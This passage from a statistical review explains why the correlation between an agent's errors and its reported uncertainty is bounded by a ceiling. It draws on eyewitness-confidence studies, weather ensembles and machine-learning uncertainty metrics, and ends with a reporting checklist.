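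### Good calibration with a low correlation

Juslin, Olsson and Winman (1996) tested witnesses an hour or a week after the event, with the culprit present in 75% of the lineups. They argued that the correlation between confidence and accuracy could be low even if confidence matched accuracy perfectly, because the correlation depends on how the witnesses are spread across the levels of confidence.

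A version of the identity ρ² = Var(u)/Var(e²) makes this easy to check. It replaces u with the stated probability of being right, and e² with 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Suppose half of the witnesses say they are 60% sure and half say 80%, and both groups are right exactly that often. The stated probabilities have a variance of 0.01. Since 70% of all answers are right, the ones and zeros have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The correlation is therefore √(0.01/0.21), or 0.22. If the two halves had instead said 40% and 100%, and been right that often, the correlation would have been 0.65. Overall accuracy is 70% and calibration is perfect in both cases. The correlation is higher in the second because the witnesses differ more in how likely they are to be right.

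Later work supports the argument. Olsson and Juslin (2002), in *Calibration of Confidence among Eyewitnesses and Earwitnesses*, concluded from two experiments that eyewitnesses can be reasonably well calibrated despite a low correlation. They also found in a meta-analysis that the correlation and calibration were only weakly related across studies. Witnesses are not always well calibrated, however. People who had to recognise a voice did worse and were overconfident even when the task was easy.

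Accuracy can differ greatly between confident and unconfident witnesses even when the correlation between confidence and accuracy is weak. Wixted and Wells describe a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells in which witnesses tried to identify a thief and a waiter. The correlations were 0.32 and 0.36, a size that courts had called weak. Yet among witnesses who picked someone, those who were 0–20% confident were right 26.6% of the time and those who were 90–100% confident were right 84.9% of the time, a difference that is useful evidence for a juror.

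Wixted and Wells then reanalysed 15 studies that used a 100-point confidence scale, counting only the witnesses who picked the suspect. Accuracy averaged 63.7% at the lowest confidence level and 97.1% at the highest, where random picking would usually give 50%. They conclude that a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean confidence and accuracy are weakly related, although a high one indicates a strong relationship. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018), in *The new science of eyewitness memory*, likewise blame the field's traditional measures for making confidence seem less useful than it is.

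These conclusions hold only for a witness's first identification, from a fair lineup, before anyone could influence the witness. In one experiment the innocent suspect's photograph was a slightly altered picture of the culprit, and even highly confident identifications were right only about 70% of the time. Accuracy would also be lower in police lineups if they contained the culprit less often than the experimental lineups did.

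### What a zero is worth

When every trial is equally hard, there are no better and worse trials for the agent's reports to separate, so a correlation of zero is, in a sense, a perfectly good result. A wine taster given ten glasses from the same bottle can't rank them by quality either, but that isn't evidence of a poor palate.

The zero doesn't show that the length estimator judges her own uncertainty badly, either. With her forty identical planks, she would get a long-run correlation of zero whether her reports wobbled between 2.2 and 2.3, which would be nearly perfect, or jumped at random between 0.1 and 20, which would be useless. Her friend could tell the two apart by checking whether her squared errors matched her reports, but the correlation would help him only if he tested her on objects that differed in difficulty.

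## How does the shape of the error distribution change the correlation?

So far the length estimator's errors have nearly always been normal, which makes κ zero in the formula for the ceiling. Other shapes change the result a good deal. Suppose her trials vary in difficulty so that ω² is 1, which means that the standard deviation of v equals its mean. The formula then shortens to

ρ = 1/√(2κ + 5).

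For normal errors, the ceiling is 1/√5, or 0.45. It rises to 0.62 if her errors are uniform (κ = −1.2), with every error up to some limit equally likely and none beyond it. Rounding to the nearest mark on a ruler produces errors like this. The ceiling falls to 0.30 if her errors follow a Laplace distribution (κ = 3), which has much heavier tails than a normal one. An error of more than three standard deviations occurs about once in 370 trials if the errors are normal, but about once in 70 if they are Laplace.

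She reports v exactly in all three cases, so her self-knowledge is equally good, but her squared errors scatter by different amounts at a given difficulty. Their standard deviation is v√(κ + 2), so on trials with v = 9 it is 8.0 for uniform errors, 12.7 for normal ones and 20.1 for Laplace ones. She can predict a smaller share of the variation in her squared errors when this scatter is larger.

The shape can also change as an agent gathers evidence. Lengyel and colleagues note that a posterior usually gets closer to normal as observations accumulate, and they assume that κ is inversely proportional to the number of observations. If the length estimator starts with Laplace errors and ω² = 1, ten observations reduce κ from 3 to 0.3 and raise her ceiling from 0.30 to 0.42. If she starts with uniform errors, the same ten observations lower her ceiling from 0.62 to 0.46, even though her estimates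 improve.

### Heavy tails from mixing easy and hard trials

Her friend can't measure κ directly because he has only one error from each trial. He can calculate the pooled kurtosis, K, from all the errors in the test. A high K doesn't necessarily mean a high κ, because mixing easy and hard trials can also raise K. The easy trials produce many small errors and the hard trials a few large ones, so the pooled errors have heavy tails even if the errors at each difficulty are normal.

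The derivation of the ceiling already contains what he needs. The average fourth power of her errors is (κ + 3)(s² + m²), where m is the mean of v and s² its variance, and her average squared error is m. Kurtosis is the first divided by the square of the second, so

K = (κ + 3)(s² + m²)/m² = (κ + 3)(1 + ω²).

When half of her objects have v = 1 and half have v = 9, ω² is 0.64, and with normal errors K is 3 × 1.64 = 4.92. The histogram of all her errors has heavier tails than a normal distribution, even though the errors on each trial are normally distributed.

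If he knows that her errors are normal at each difficulty, he can work backwards from K to her ceiling. In that case ω² is (K − 3)/3, and putting this into the formula for ρ gives

ρ² = (K − 3) / (3(K − 1)).

With K = 4.92 this is 1.92/11.76, or 0.163, and its square root is the same 0.404 as before. The ceiling is zero at K = 3, rises to 0.45 at K = 6 and 0.52 at K = 12, and approaches 0.577 as K grows. So heavy tails lower the ceiling if the errors at each difficulty have them, but they go with a higher ceiling if they come from differences in difficulty. Conrad and Kleen find the second pattern in finance, where a volatility model with an extra source of variation produces returns with higher kurtosis.

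### One histogram, many ceilings

The two kinds of heavy tails can produce identical histograms. Suppose the length estimator judges planks that are all equally hard to judge, with v = 5, and her errors are Laplace. On another day the light keeps changing. Her errors are normal at any given brightness, but v now follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5, in which small values are the most common and larger ones become steadily rarer. Over many trials the two histograms have the same shape and width, and K is 6 for both. In the first case K is (3 + 3) × 1, and in the second it is 3 × (1 + 1), because an exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean.

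*Representation for the Gauss-Laplace Transmutation* (Ding and Blitzstein, 2015) gives a short proof that the histograms match. Let Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ and Z₄ be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. The sum Z₁² + Z₂² has an exponential distribution with mean 2, so it can serve as the changing variance.
2. For any given Z₁ and Z₂, the quantity Z₁Z₃ + Z₂Z₄ is normal with variance Z₁² + Z₂². It therefore behaves exactly like an error on a trial of that difficulty.
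3. A product of two independent normal draws has the same distribution as half the difference of their squares. The error therefore behaves like (Z₁² + Z₂²)/2 − (Z₃² + Z₄²)/2, which is the difference between two independent exponential quantities with mean 1.
4. Such a difference has a Laplace distribution.

Two light bulbs whose lifetimes follow the same exponential distribution illustrate the last step. When one fails, the other's remaining life has the same distribution as when it was new, and each bulb is equally likely to last longer. The difference between their lifetimes is therefore an exponential variable with a random sign, which has a Laplace distribution.

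The ceiling is 0.447 with changing light and zero (strictly, undefined) with equally hard planks. The same Laplace histogram can also come from a mixture of uniform errors with different limits, or from errors whose size she knows but whose direction she doesn't. In every case, her squared errors have a variance of (K − 1)m², so the ceiling is √(ω²/(K − 1)), which is √(ω²/5) here.

| Errors at a fixed difficulty | κ | ω² | K | Ceiling |
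|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Normal | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0.45 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 2.33 | 6 | 0.68 |
| Known size, unknown direction | −2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Even from a perfect histogram of a person's errors, you couldn't work out whether the highest correlation they could achieve between error and reported uncertainty was 0, 1 or something in between.

This happens because difficulty depends on what the agent can detect. Suppose two people judge planks in the same changing light and make equally large errors. The first notices every change in the light, so v varies for her and her ceiling is 0.447. The second notices none of the changes, so every plank is equally hard given what he can detect, his errors are Laplace, and his ceiling is zero. Someone who could detect changes accounting for half of the variance in difficulty would have a ceiling of √(0.5/5) = 0.32.

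A third person might notice the light but never think to widen her margins. She would also score zero, although her ceiling is 0.447. She scores zero because she lacks self-knowledge, whereas the second person lacks information, but you can't tell the two people apart from their errors.

### Signs of mixing in real errors

People's errors often have heavy tails. Jabar and Anderson, in *Probability Shapes Perceptual Precision*, showed 20 students a striped patch for 60 milliseconds and had them rotate a line to match its tilt. On each side of the screen, some tilts appeared far more often than others. The students' errors had an average excess kurtosis of 3.15 for the rare tilts and 4.86 for the common ones, so K was 6.15 and 7.86. The ceilings on the correlation would be about 0.45 and 0.49 if the heavy tails came entirely from normal errors at varying difficulty, and zero if all the trials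 were equally hard.

Jabar and Anderson checked that the tails weren't a by-product of measuring angles, which can't be more than 90° wrong. When they fitted the angular equivalent of a normal distribution to each student's errors, the curves had an excess kurtosis of only about 0.5. They suggest that expecting a tilt sharpens perception, which turns fairly good estimates into very good ones but does little to reduce large errors caused by distraction or a slip of the hand. That would be a mixture of difficulties, and the students may have been aware of some of their lapses. But they didn't report their uncertainty in this experiment, so we can't tell how much of the mixture they could detect.

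If an agent reports its uncertainty, a rough test is to divide each error by the reported standard deviation, which gives a z-score. If the reports are right, this puts every trial on the same scale and removes the effect of mixing, so any remaining heavy tails must be present at each difficulty. The length estimator's six errors from the first table become 0.5, −1, 1.5, 0.33, −0.67 and 1.67, and their kurtosis drops from 3.5 to 1.8. Her 5 cm error no longer stands out because she reported a margin of 3 cm for it.

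*Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) compares the tails of the errors with those of the z-scores in nine sets of machine-learning predictions about molecules and materials. It uses a measure based on the gap between the mean and the median of the squared values, rather than kurtosis. This measure is about 0.64 for a normal distribution and approaches 1 as the tails get heavier. In one set of molecular energies, it was 0.98 for the errors and 0.78 for the z-scores, so differences in difficulty seem to explain much of the tail. In a set on perovskites, a family of crystals, the two values were almost equal, at 0.96 and 0.95. The z-scores had heavier tails than a normal distribution in all nine sets, and only two of the 33 sets in a later collection had z-scores that looked normal.

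These results make it risky to assume normal errors when calculating a ceiling, but they don't prove that κ is high. Wrong reports can also give the z-scores heavy tails, because a moderate error divided by a margin that is far too small gives a very large z-score. Pernot accepts that either a high κ or wrong reports could explain the mismatch with normal errors.

### What one large error can do

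Heavy tails also make the correlation unreliable in samples of ordinary size. Suppose the length estimator has judged 100 objects, half with v = 1 and half with v = 9, and her results so far match the long-run values exactly. On trial 101 she misses by 15 cm. The table shows how this miss changes the correlation between squared error and reported variance, as well as two alternatives, the correlation between absolute error and reported standard deviation and the rank correlation.

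| Correlation | First 100 trials | After a 15 cm miss at "give or take 1" | After a 15 cm miss at "give or take 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error and variance | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Absolute error and standard deviation | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Ranks | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

If she had said "give or take 1", one bad trial in 101 would remove most of the evidence that she knows anything about her errors. The squared version also falls when she said "give or take 3", even though that was the wider of her two margins and so the right one to choose. The miss adds a value of 225 to a column of squared errors that averages 5, which increases the column's variation far more than its covariance with her reports.

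With normal errors and v = 9, such a miss would happen less than once in a million trials. With Laplace errors it would happen about once in 1,200, and smaller outliers would be common. In sets of 100 trials with these two difficulties, a standard large-sample approximation gives her an average correlation of 0.40 with a standard deviation of about 0.06 if her errors are normal, and 0.27 with a standard deviation of about 0.12 if they are Laplace.

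Researchers usually express that uncertainty as a confidence interval, often by bootstrapping, which means recalculating a statistic on many random resamplings of the data. Pernot tested how well this works for statistics simpler than a correlation, using 1,000 simulated datasets of 5,000 cases each, in which every reported uncertainty was correct. A 95% interval for the average squared z-score should contain the correct value, 1, in about 95% of the datasets. It did when the errors were normally distributed at each difficulty, even if the difficulties varied enormously. But when the errors had very heavy tails at each difficulty, only about 65% of the intervals contained 1. The correlation between squared error and reported uncertainty should be at least as vulnerable, since its denominator contains the fourth powers of the errors.

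If the tails are heavy enough, K is infinite and the ceiling formula no longer applies. The sample correlation then may not converge to the formula's value, however many trials there are. This may happen in real data, because the curves that Pernot fitted to the squared errors imply infinite kurtosis in six of the nine datasets. But a fitted curve is weak evidence about the far end of a tail. Jabar and Anderson had the same problem with human data, because only 3.7% of their students' errors reached 45° and the tails varied a lot between students.

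### Absolute errors

Using absolute errors is an obvious way to give large misses less weight. It also has a ceiling, and the derivation is similar. If errors are normal, the average absolute error on a trial is √(2/π), or 0.798, times the standard deviation. Let c be the standard deviation of the reported standard deviations divided by their mean. An agent whose reports are exactly right then has a correlation of

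ρ = 0.798 / √(1 + 0.363/c²),

where 0.363 is 1 − 2/π. The length estimator's margins of 1 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so c is 0.5 and her ceiling is 0.798/√2.45, or 0.51.

Weather forecasters have used this version for decades. Grimit and Mass credit its limit of 0.798 to a 1993 paper by Houtekamer in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*. Hopson, Weiss and Webster list it next to the limit for squared errors, √(1/3) or 0.577, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*. A perfect forecaster's score therefore depends partly on the choice of error and spread measures. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) makes this point about forecasts generally.

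In practice, the ceilings for absolute and squared errors hardly differ, even though the limit is higher for absolute errors. According to Grimit and Mass, the logarithm of a real ensemble's spread typically has a standard deviation between 0.3 and 0.5 over time. If the spread follows the log-normal distribution that they assume, the ceiling over this range runs from 0.36 to 0.53 for absolute errors and from 0.36 to 0.49 for squared errors.

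Heavy tails lower the ceiling less in the absolute version than in the squared one. If the length estimator's errors at each difficulty were Laplace instead of normal, her ceiling would drop from 0.51 to 0.41 in the absolute version and from 0.40 to 0.27 in the squared one. A test with no variation in difficulty has a c of zero, so using the absolute version doesn't help.

### Ranks

Rank correlation goes further and ignores the size of the errors, using only their order. The largest miss in the test gets the same rank whether it is 15 cm or 150 cm, which is why the last row of the table barely changed.

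Using ranks also removes the upper limit of 0.577. Taking logarithms keeps the errors in the same order, and on a logarithmic scale the random variation in the squared error doesn't grow with the difficulty. The rank correlation therefore approaches one as the difficulties spread over a wider range. If half the errors have a variance of 1 and half have a variance of 100, the highest possible correlation is 0.44 for squared errors, 0.64 for absolute errors and 0.76 for ranks.

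The spread of difficulty still matters just as much. In *Uncertain of uncertainties*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) drew normal errors with known standard deviations and calculated the rank correlation between the errors and the standard deviations. It was 0.55 when the standard deviations covered a wide range and 0.31 when they ran only from 0.5 to 1.5, which Rasmussen and colleagues consider more realistic for chemical predictions. In the colour-memory experiment by Honig, Ma and Fougnie, the rank correlation between arc size and error was also 0.31. Perfect uncertainty reports would give that correlation if the trials varied in difficulty as in the narrower simulation, but it is only a little over half of what they would give if the trials varied as in the wider one.

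Researchers have interpreted similar rank correlations in opposite ways because they had no ceiling to compare them with. Rasmussen and colleagues cite one team that got values between 0.2 and 0.65 and called its uncertainties a useful proxy for error, and another that got 0.52 and warned against relying on the order of its uncertainties. Rasmussen and colleagues propose simulating the ceiling. They take a model's reported uncertainties, draw a random normal error for each one, calculate the rank correlation, and repeat this 1,000 times. For a model trained on 100 molecules to predict a chemical property called logP, the simulated correlation averaged 0.19 and the real one was 0.11. The simulation needs no formula, but it assumes that errors are normal and that the spread of the reported uncertainties is the true spread of difficulty.

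Ignoring the size of errors also has a drawback. If the 15 cm miss was a slip in writing down the answer, limiting its influence makes sense. But if the length estimator is measuring shelves for an alcove, one miss of that size may matter more than all her other errors together, and she would deserve credit for anticipating it. But in the table, a 15 cm miss at "give or take 3" raises her rank correlation by only 0.01.

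## What can the correlation not detect, and what should be reported with it?

Shrinking all of the length estimator's margins from centimetres to millimetres left ρ unchanged. Adding 5 to every u would also leave it unchanged, because the calculation compares each report with her average report, which cancels out the constant. It then divides by the standard deviation of her reports, which cancels out any multiplier.

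Suppose half of her objects have v = 1, half have v = 4, and her errors are normally distributed. Her ceiling is 0.34, and she reaches it whether she reports the true variances, 1 and 4, or a hundredth of them, 0.01 and 0.04. In the second case, her margins would be 1 mm and 2 mm instead of 1 cm and 2 cm, and 92% of her errors would be larger than the margin she gave, compared with 32% if she reported the true variances.

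A consistent correlation between squared error and predicted variance shows where a model's deficiencies are, but not how large they are. A user who took the length estimator's millimetres at face value would be badly misled about the size of its errors. *Structure and Distribution Metric for Quantifying the Quality of Uncertainty* (2022), which proposes this correlation for testing neural networks, concludes that a model with a consistent correlation "honestly informs the user of its deficiencies", but this is true only of where they are.

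Ignoring the scale is sometimes useful. The length of a pen stroke, which Lengyel and colleagues used as a report of uncertainty, has no natural unit. *n-MeRCI* (2019) proposes a measure for machine-learning models that is designed to ignore scale. Before comparing models, it multiplies all of each model's margins by the smallest single factor that makes them cover a chosen percentage of that model's errors. Ignoring the scale becomes a problem when someone needs to act on the margins themselves.

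### The logarithmic score

The usual way to penalise a wrong scale is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability density that the agent gave to the true value. If the agent's estimate and u describe a normal distribution, the score on one trial is

score = −½ ln(2πu) − e²/(2u).

Higher scores are better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The first term raises the score when the margin is narrow, and the second lowers it when the error is large relative to the margin. If the length estimator is off by 1 cm, she scores −1.4 if she reported u = 1 and −48.6 if she reported u = 0.01.

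Averaged over many trials of difficulty v, reporting u instead of v costs

½ × (v/u − 1 − ln(v/u)) nats per trial.

This is zero when u = v and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting her honest variance. If she reports a hundredth of it, v/u is 100 and she loses ½ × (99 − 4.6), about 47 nats per trial. If she reports a hundred times her honest variance, she loses 1.8 nats. The average depends on her errors only through their mean square, so the honest variance is her best report even if the errors have heavy tails.

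Lengyel and colleagues designed their experiment with this in mind. They scored each answer with a version of the logarithmic score for angles and told people to maximise it. During the main sessions, people saw only their average score after every ten trials, so that they couldn't develop simple strategies based on feedback.

### Noise in the reports and in the estimates

People rarely report exactly what they believe. The supplement by Lengyel and colleagues adds two kinds of random noise to an otherwise perfect agent, one in the reported uncertainty and one in the estimate. Let the noise in u have variance a, and let the noise in the estimate have variance b and excess kurtosis κ_b. Both average zero and are independent of everything else. The correlation becomes

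ρ = s² / √( [(κ + 3)s² + (κ + 2)m² + (κ_b + 2)b² + 4bm] × [s² + a] ),

where m and s² are again the mean and variance of v. (The supplement also gives a rearranged version, but that one leaves out a division by m in the last noise term, so its answer would change if the length estimator switched from centimetres to inches.)

Report noise appears only in the second bracket. If a equals s², the bracket doubles and ρ falls by a factor of √2. For the length estimator, m is 2.5 and s² is 2.25, and her correlation drops from 0.34 to 0.24. This is not an extreme amount of noise. She would have it if each u were, at random, 51% too high or 51% too low, so that she said "give or take 0.70" or "1.23" instead of 1, and "1.39" or "2.46" instead of 2. (This noise is larger on hard objects than on easy ones, but only its average variance matters here.)

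Now suppose that her reports are exact, but her hand slips when she writes down her estimates. If the slips are normal with a variance of 1 cm², the first bracket grows from 19.25 to 31.25 and ρ falls to 0.27. If she knew about the slips, she would correct her reports by adding 1 to each, saying 2 and 5 instead of 1 and 4. But ρ would still be 0.27, because adding a constant never changes it, and 0.27 is the highest ρ possible for difficulties of 2 and 5. The slips make the trials more alike in difficulty, so the correlation falls even for someone who allows for them perfectly.

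Noise of this kind can also hide an improvement. If she moved closer to everything, her margins would halve, and without slips her ceiling would stay at 0.34. But if the slips stayed as large as before, her correlation would fall to 0.16, even though her estimates would be better.

### Small ensembles

When the agent is a weather ensemble, u is noisy because it is the variance among the ensemble's parallel predictions, or runs, and ten runs give only a rough estimate of that variance. Some forecasts have a large or small variance only by chance, so the errors are on average smaller than a large variance suggests and larger than a small variance suggests.

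Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, work out what this does to the slope of squared error on predicted variance. The slope should be 1 for a perfectly reliable system with infinitely many runs. With fewer runs, the expected slope is

variance of the true difficulty / (variance of the true difficulty + noise variance).

For normal errors and n runs, the average noise variance is 2/(n − 1) times the average of v². If v is 1 or 4, the expected slope is 0.54 with ten runs and 0.93 with a hundred. If v is 4.5 or 5.5, it is only 0.04 with ten runs and 0.33 with a hundred. A forecaster who saw a slope of 0.04 might well discard the system, when the only problem is too few runs. The correlation also falls, by the square root of the same ratio, so with ten runs and v equal to 1 or 4 it drops from 0.34 to 0.25.

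Their correction changes the benchmark slope rather than the data. With at least four runs per forecast, anyone can estimate how noisy each forecast's variance is, and from that the expected slope, without using the observed weather. Spaeth and Roberts tested this on forecasts of weekly temperature four weeks ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They first treated one run as the real weather, which makes the system reliable by construction, and the predicted slopes matched the actual ones almost perfectly across the globe. Against real temperatures, the slope differed significantly from the prediction over only about 15% of the area.

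That result favours the forecasts, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. Small ensembles push the slopes of both good and bad systems towards zero, which makes a bad system harder to detect, as Spaeth and Roberts acknowledge. Rupp, Spaeth and Birner (2025), in *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows*, had already found that the slope depends on sampling error, on how much the true uncertainty varies and on how well the model represents that variation. Adding runs reduces only the sampling error. In eastern Canada, they found that changes in spread were hardly informative even with 100 runs, which they attributed to a lack of slow changes in the true uncertainty there.

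### The slope and intercept

The slope is also useful to report alongside the correlation for agents that aren't ensembles. If reports are right at every level, a line fitted to squared error against u has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The table shows the length estimator's results under six ways of reporting the same two difficulties, v = 1 and v = 4. The last column is the logarithmic score she loses per trial compared with honest reports.

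| What she reports (cm²) | ρ | Slope | Intercept | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.34 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 and 0.04 | 0.34 | 100 | 0 | 47.2 |
| 6 and 9 | 0.34 | 1 | −5 | 0.30 |
| 2.5 every time | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0.11 |
| 1 and 4, each 51% too high or too low | 0.24 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| The same noisy reports, moved halfway to 2.5 | 0.24 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |

The slope and intercept reveal the wrong scale in the second row and the wrong level in the third. They also show how to adjust for noise. The noisy reports in the fifth row are hardly better than reporting 2.5 every time, because she treats random variation as real differences in difficulty. Moving every report halfway to the average removes nearly half of the loss without changing ρ. Rupp and colleagues propose rescaling ensemble variances for a similar purpose.

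The last row also shows the limit of this remedy. Its slope and intercept are as good as those in the first row, but its reports contain less information. Levi and colleagues therefore recommend stating both the calibration error and how much the reported uncertainties vary.

A straight line can also fit badly. Rasmussen and colleagues divided a model's chemical predictions into groups with similar uncertainty and compared the typical error in each group with the typical uncertainty. For one neural network the slope was 1.12 and the intercept −0.05, close to the ideal values of 1 and 0. But the points were so scattered that the line accounted for only 31% of their variation, and the rank correlation between individual errors and uncertainties was −0.04. Plotting the groups reveals this scatter, which the slope and intercept don't measure.

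Checking only the overall average is worse. Rasmussen and colleagues found that, in models of another type, low uncertainties were too low and high ones were too high, and the two faults cancelled in a standard measure of average calibration. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, make a similar complaint that weather centres often treat equal average spread and average error as proof of a reliable ensemble, when that equality is necessary but not sufficient.

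Reports can be right on average at every level of u and still be wrong for recognisable kinds of question. For example, when the length estimator says "give or take 2", her margin might be too narrow for shiny objects and too wide for dull ones, with the two balancing out. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) recommends recording a relevant feature of each case, since errors and uncertainties alone can't reveal this problem.

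Estimating the slope precisely also takes a lot of data. With 100 trials, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.27 when v = 1 and 4, but 1.4 when v = 4.5 and 5.5. In the second case, about a quarter of experiments would give a negative slope even for a perfect agent.

### What the logarithmic score adds, and what it mixes together

The logarithmic score penalises every fault in the table, and it can rank sets of uncertainties differently from the correlation. Rasmussen and colleagues compared two sets of uncertainties for the same predictions from one neural network. The second set had the higher rank correlation with the errors, 0.23 against 0.17, but the first had the better logarithmic score, by 0.04 nats per molecule, because the second set covered too narrow a range. When they stretched the second set with a more flexible linear fit, the gap in score halved and the set's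 rank correlation stayed at 0.23.

This comparison is fair because the errors were identical. When agents' errors differ, the score reflects both self-knowledge and skill. Suppose a rival's errors are half as large as the length estimator's, so that v is 0.25 and 1, but he reports 0.625 every time. He can't tell his good estimates from his bad ones, yet he scores better than she does by 0.58 nats per trial, even if her reports are perfect. Rasmussen and colleagues likewise warn that the more accurate of two models can have the better score even if its uncertainties are completely random.

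Subtracting a baseline removes most of this advantage. The baseline is the score each agent would get by always reporting its own mean squared error, so the difference shows how much its actual reports add. The length estimator's honest reports add 0.11 nats, and the rival's add nothing. Her 0.11 still depends on how much difficulty varies, so it isn't a pure measure of self-knowledge either. The score also remains sensitive to outliers, because a single 15 cm miss at "give or take 1" carries a penalty of more than 110 nats.

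### Dividing by the ceiling

Weather researchers have long compared the correlation with its ceiling. Hopson and colleagues proposed the score

(r − r_ref) / (r_perfect − r_ref),

where r is the observed correlation, r_ref is that of a simple baseline, and r_perfect comes from treating one run of the ensemble as the truth. They looked at rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra catchment at four lead times between one and ten days. The observed correlations were 0.33, 0.41, 0.39 and 0.36, and the ceilings were 0.68, 0.56, 0.53 and 0.49. With a baseline of zero, the scores are 0.49, 0.73, 0.74 and 0.73. The last three correlations look slightly different from one another but are equally close to what was possible, and the first is much further away. (A ceiling of 0.68 is above the limit for squared normal errors, so they probably used absolute errors here.)

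The baseline doesn't have to be zero. One of their options is a rule that uses forecast rainfall as a cue to difficulty, predicting larger errors when the forecast is heavier. The score then measures what the ensemble's spread adds to that cue. In their data, the rule outperformed the spread.

The ceiling is hard to find. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) favours a reference based on random errors, and Rasmussen and colleagues propose a simulated ceiling of this kind. But they draw the random errors from the agent's own reports, which is circular. If the reports vary too much or too little, so will the ω² calculated from them.

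The length estimator's noisy reports in the table vary so much that ω² seems to be 0.72 instead of 0.36, which would put her ceiling at 0.42. Her correlation of 0.24 is then 58% of the ceiling, when the right figure is 71%. If her reports had no noise but were too close together, at 1.75 and 3.25, the calculated ceiling would be 0.20 and her correlation would be 172% of it. The second set of uncertainties that Rasmussen and colleagues compared were also too close together. Their rank correlation of 0.23 was well above their simulated ceiling of 0.13, which rose to 0.24 when the researchers stretched the uncertainties.

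A better approach is to estimate ω² from the errors alone. If her friend shows her every object twice, weeks apart, and v is the same both times, the two squared errors on an object have nothing in common except its difficulty. Their covariance across objects therefore equals the variance of v. Here it would be 2.25, and dividing by the square of the mean squared error gives ω² = 2.25/6.25 = 0.36. The pooled kurtosis then provides the other missing quantity, since

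κ = K/(1 + ω²) − 3.

With K = 4.08, κ is 4.08/1.36 − 3 = 0, and the ceiling is 0.34, as it should be.

The calculation uses none of her reports, but it would need more than 2,000 objects to estimate the 2.25 with a standard error of 0.5. It would also miss changes in difficulty that come from her own attention on the day, and an illusion that misled her about the same object both times would inflate the result. Choosing a few conditions in advance, such as near and far, and comparing the mean squared error in each would take less data, but it leaves out any variation within the conditions. With either method, she may be unable to detect some of the variation, in which case she couldn't reach the calculated ceiling even with perfect self-knowledge, so it is wise to publish a range of ceilings.

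Even a correct ratio does not detect two problems. It is unaffected by the scale of the reports, so an agent that states a hundredth of its variance gets 100%. An agent can also get closer to its ceiling because the ceiling has fallen. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* found that statistical corrections could make forecasts as reliable as a perfect ensemble by this standard, but lose some of the information that the varying spread might have carried. The paper therefore treats whether the spread varies enough to be useful as a separate question.

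### Comparing agents

Two agents should at least face the same trials if their correlations are to be compared, because the correlation can depend heavily on the choice of trials. Rasmussen and colleagues trained a network on a simple curve, using examples between −4 and 4. The rank correlation between its error and uncertainty was 0.05 when they tested it on that range, and 0.65 when they extended the test to −6 to 6, so that a third of the test points lay outside the training range.

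Even when two agents judge the same trials, their correlations aren't comparable, because v depends on the agent as well as the question. Suppose the length estimator and a surveyor judge the same near and far objects. Her variances are 1 and 4, and the surveyor's are 1 and 2 because of better training with distant objects. Both report their variances exactly, so they know equally well what errors to expect, but the surveyor's correlation is only 0.22, while hers is 0.34. Someone who ranked them by ρ would conclude that training had damaged the surveyor's self-knowledge. Discarding trials until the two have the same average error wouldn't solve this, since ρ depends on how the difficulties are spread around the average.

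Comparing two sets of reports about the same answers avoids the problem. If the length estimator and her friend both say how far off they expect each of her estimates to be, the squared errors are the same for both. The ceiling is also the same if it is based on everything the two of them know between them. The ratio of their correlations then shows whose reports follow the difficulty more closely. The same comparison works for two methods of attaching error bars to one model's predictions. This is a fair test of how well the reports separate good answers from bad, but not of the reports' scale.

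Ensemble size also has to be taken into account, because a larger ensemble will have a higher correlation and a steeper slope even with the same underlying model. The European Centre runs its current four-week forecasts 101 times, but it runs the forecasts for past years that researchers use to check the system only 11 times. Spaeth and Roberts warn that slopes from the small ensembles don't apply to the large ones.

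### A checklist

Anyone who publishes an error–uncertainty correlation should also:

- state the number of trials, whether the errors are squared or absolute, and whether the uncertainties are variances or standard deviations, and give a confidence interval;
- describe how difficulty varied, with the mean squared error for each condition chosen in advance;
- give a ceiling, or a range of them, and explain where ω² and κ came from;
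- plot average squared error against reported variance in groups, and give the slope and intercept with their intervals;
- compare the slope with the value expected for the number of runs, if the uncertainties come from an ensemble;
- give the logarithmic score next to the score for a constant report;
- calculate the correlation that an obvious difficulty cue would achieve on its own;
- compare agents on reports about the same answers if possible, and otherwise give each agent's mean squared error and its own ceiling.

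## What has the correlation shown about people?

Lengyel and colleagues worked out the ceiling to find out how people use the time they spend looking at something. People usually judge a picture better when they see it for longer. The standard explanation is that they keep gathering evidence from it, but they could also be using the time to work out what the evidence they already have implies. Errors shrink in both cases, so researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from errors alone. But the correlation between error and reported uncertainty should change differently with time depending on which explanation is right.

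Five people, one of whom knew the experiment's aim, each did three or four sessions of 900 trials. On each trial they saw a ring of one to six short lines, each with its own tilt and contrast, for one of nine display times between 50 and 600 milliseconds. A patch of random noise then replaced the lines, and a red circle marked where one of them had been. The person drew a single stroke on a tablet. Its angle showed their estimate of that line's tilt, and its length showed their uncertainty, with a longer stroke for a less certain answer. If shorter strokes had meant less certainty, uncertain answers would have had larger errors simply because it is harder to show an angle precisely with a short stroke. The stroke took less than half a second on average, which left little time for deliberation.

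### Gathering evidence or drawing samples

Suppose the length estimator glimpses each object several times. If every glimpse is equally informative, ten glimpses reduce v to a tenth of its starting value on every trial. The ceiling on her correlation therefore stays at 0.404 if her errors are normally distributed, but the correlation itself falls if slips of the hand make up a growing share of her error.

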